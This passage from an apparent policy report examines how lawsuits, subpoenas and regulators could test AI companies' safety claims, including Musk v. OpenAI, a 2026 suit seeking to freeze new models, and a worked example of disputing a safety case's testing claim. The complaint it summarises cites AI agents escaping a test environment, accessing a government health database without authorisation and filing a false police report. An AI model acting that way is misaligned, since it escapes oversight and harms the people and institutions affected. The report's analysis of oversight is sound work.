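Alabama issued the subpoena under its law on deceptive trade practices, so the state would most naturally ask whether OpenAI misled its customers, not whether the tests were safe. The same documents may contain the answers to both questions. They go to the attorney general and may never become public unless the state sues.

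Eight other states (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) did sue OpenAI, filing separate cases in their own courts on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that they accused the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that they also complained about hacking.

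Some of the states want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to demonstrate this before proceeding, rather like an applicant for a reactor licence. A judge is unlikely to order that in a consumer protection case, and there is no accepted way to demonstrate alignment. But insiders' evidence about failed tests would be clearly relevant to the states' request.

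### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit shows that a civil case can bring out a lot of internal evidence, though the court may need little of it to reach a decision. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He later sued his fellow founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and profiting from it.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a document in which people who are not parties to a case offer the court their help. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that the law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted it for them. According to The Decoder, they argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had attracted people who cared about safety, and that the planned restructuring would remove important controls. One of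 them, Todor Markov, alleged that Altman had misled staff about the company's confidentiality agreements.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally sound enough to proceed, and she wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues. She had a good point, because a judge at that stage normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so more evidence for them would not change the ruling, and nobody can cross-examine a brief.

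The judge turned the former employees away because they offered facts, which were the most valuable thing they had to offer. To get those facts before the court, they needed a party to call them as witnesses. An intervenor at a reactor hearing could have called its own witnesses.

Discovery then produced evidence that no former employee could have supplied. Court filings made public in January 2026 included Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk and turn it into a company without him. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, had confirmed under oath at a pretrial deposition in October 2025 that he wrote a 52-page memorandum in 2023 accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

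Questioning under oath also separated what Sutskever knew from what he had heard. When the lawyers asked where he had got his information, he said that much of it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned.

The three-week trial in Oakland harmed both sides, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). This left the question of charitable trust undecided, as Michigan Public (2026) noted. The court received notes, memoranda and testimony about what the founders had promised, but did not rule on whether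 they had broken the promise.

Even a win for Musk would have settled little about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that he had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. The judge could grant or refuse these requests without deciding whether any model was dangerous.

Most of the evidence concerned OpenAI's purpose and its leaders' honesty, so it bears on safety only indirectly. Evidence that an executive misled colleagues gives readers a reason to check the company's safety claims more carefully, but it doesn't show what a model can do. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal described an episode that involved both honesty and safety. Altman reportedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said one version of GPT-4 did not need review by the company's safety board, but the top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that impression.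 A court could test this account by questioning all three and reading their messages. It would learn that a review had nearly been skipped, but it still would not know what the review would have found.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California probably had more effect on OpenAI's purpose than the trial did. They supervise charities and could act without having lost any money. In October 2025 they let the company restructure on conditions, one of which preserved a safety committee's power to halt the release of a model. Former employees had campaigned for them to intervene.

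### The loss-of-control lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco in a case directly about safety (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models.

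The complaint's introduction lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the companies' own leaders on the larger risks. It also cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing from that week in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

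None of this required a dissident, but insiders would be more useful for the next step, showing that a company knew about a particular failure and went ahead. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarised the groups' claim as one of knowingly creating a catastrophic risk. General warnings about the future are weaker proof of that than a test report and the name of the manager who received it.

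The plaintiffs first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private parties suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has some chance. But California judges may also decline a case that would require them to make complex economic policy, and a freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers surely comes close to that. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster.

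If the case survives, the groups will have better access to evidence than most intervenors did. Plaintiffs in California can usually request documents soon after serving the complaint, although a judge may make them wait. They can also subpoena former employees. Courts generally do not let a private confidentiality agreement block compelled testimony, so someone who could not safely talk to a reporter might be able to answer the same questions in a deposition.

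Investors may also bring lawsuits. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion. People who buy these shares can sue if the company's registration statement was materially false, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But federal law usually postpones discovery until a judge has found the complaint specific enough, so investors need details before they can use discovery to get evidence from the company. Nuclear intervenors had the same problem with their contentions. Investors' lawyers often get these details by interviewing former employees, whom they quote anonymously in the complaint.

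### Testing one claim in a safety case

All these forums work better when a company has made specific claims. A system card may describe testing as "extensive", which is too vague for an insider to disprove with a date or document. A published safety case would have to state the claims its conclusion depends on, and an insider could then contest each one.

Suppose a company argues that its new model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. One supporting claim is that the dangerous capability tests had enough time. Because "enough time" is too vague, the safety case specifies that the testers had the final version of the model for fifteen working days and made at least 300 attempts at each task.

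The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. If it has a 1 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, the chance that testers see at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about 95 per cent with 300 attempts but only about 39 per cent with 50, so testers who are hurried and stop at 50 would probably miss the danger.

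Now suppose an engineer has a message that the training team sent to the testers at the end of the twelfth day, saying that a further-trained version had replaced the one they were using and that the company would release the new one. The testers had the final version for three days, not fifteen, so the claim as written is false. Nobody has to trust the engineer's judgement or motives, because the company's own systems should hold the same message with the same date. The message removes one of the reasons the company gave for thinking the model safe, though it does not show that the model is dangerous.

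The company could show that the message concerned a different model. It could accept the date but argue that the extra training affected only the model's tone, and support this with a comparison in which both versions scored the same. It could say that its tests were automated and that three days were enough for 300 attempts, which would be a good answer if the logs confirmed it. Or it could withdraw the claim and rely on its other protections, such as filters that block questions about pathogens.

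In most of these replies, the company accepts the fact but disputes its importance, as General Electric did with its cracked parts. The replies are still useful because each points to another record that somebody could check. For example, if the company relies on the comparison, a challenger would want to know who chose the tasks and whether the testers ran them before or after the release.

At present, the company itself would decide whether its answer was good enough, at least until the release. After that, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, and a judge would decide. But the law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so the company might escape a penalty if the people who wrote the safety case had not known about the switch. The AI Office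 could demand the logs and run its own tests. Neither the attorney general nor the AI Office would have to let the engineer or a citizens' group question the testers.

An outside evaluator might catch the error sooner. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices, equipment and internal tools. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that METR can publish its risk assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. An evaluator with this access could compare the date of the final version with the test logs in an afternoon. But it could not compel a reluctant witness or stop the release, and it has access because the company invited it.

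Publishing safety cases would also give companies a reason to word them vaguely. A lawyer who sees that "fifteen working days" could lead to a lawsuit will suggest "an appropriate period". Publication would therefore achieve little unless a regulator specified what a safety case must state, such as the dates on which testers received each version.

### Delay, dangerous information and rivals

The most obvious objection to giving outsiders a hearing is that it would take too long. The emergency cooling hearing sat for 125 days, and some AI companies now release important new models within weeks of each other, so a full hearing on one model might end after its successor had come out. Some supporters of licensing AI models want Congress to exempt licensing from ordinary administrative procedure so that regulators can keep up. A licensing system with that exemption would lack much of what made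 reactor licensing useful to insiders.

The objection is weaker for narrow disputes. An official with access to the logs could settle the question of the three days in less than a week. Regulators could also examine a company's testing methods once, instead of for every model, much as the AEC moved the cooling question out of individual licence cases. The familiar risk is that a challenger might then be unable to dispute the approved method when a new model made it inadequate.

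Hearings and subpoenas could also spread dangerous information. Alabama's last request covers all materials on tests that prompt OpenAI's models to carry out advanced attacks, so a full answer would give a state consumer protection office descriptions of those attacks. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned that the sensitive details gathered under the federal framework could become a target. Courts can limit the risk with protective orders, as the licensing board did after the Black Fox subpoena.

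Rivals and campaigners may also sue to serve their own interests. Musk runs a competitor of OpenAI, and William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence against Musk's lawsuit, called the suit hypocritical. A competitor could use discovery to look for trade secrets or to unsettle investors before a share sale. Judges can limit such misuse, for example by letting only outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive papers.

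Brockman's notes were genuine regardless of Musk's motives. His motives matter more for what a lawsuit leaves out, because lawyers ask the questions that help their client win. A rival with weak safety practices of its own has little reason to establish in court how long a company should test its models, and it can drop the case whenever the other side offers good enough terms.
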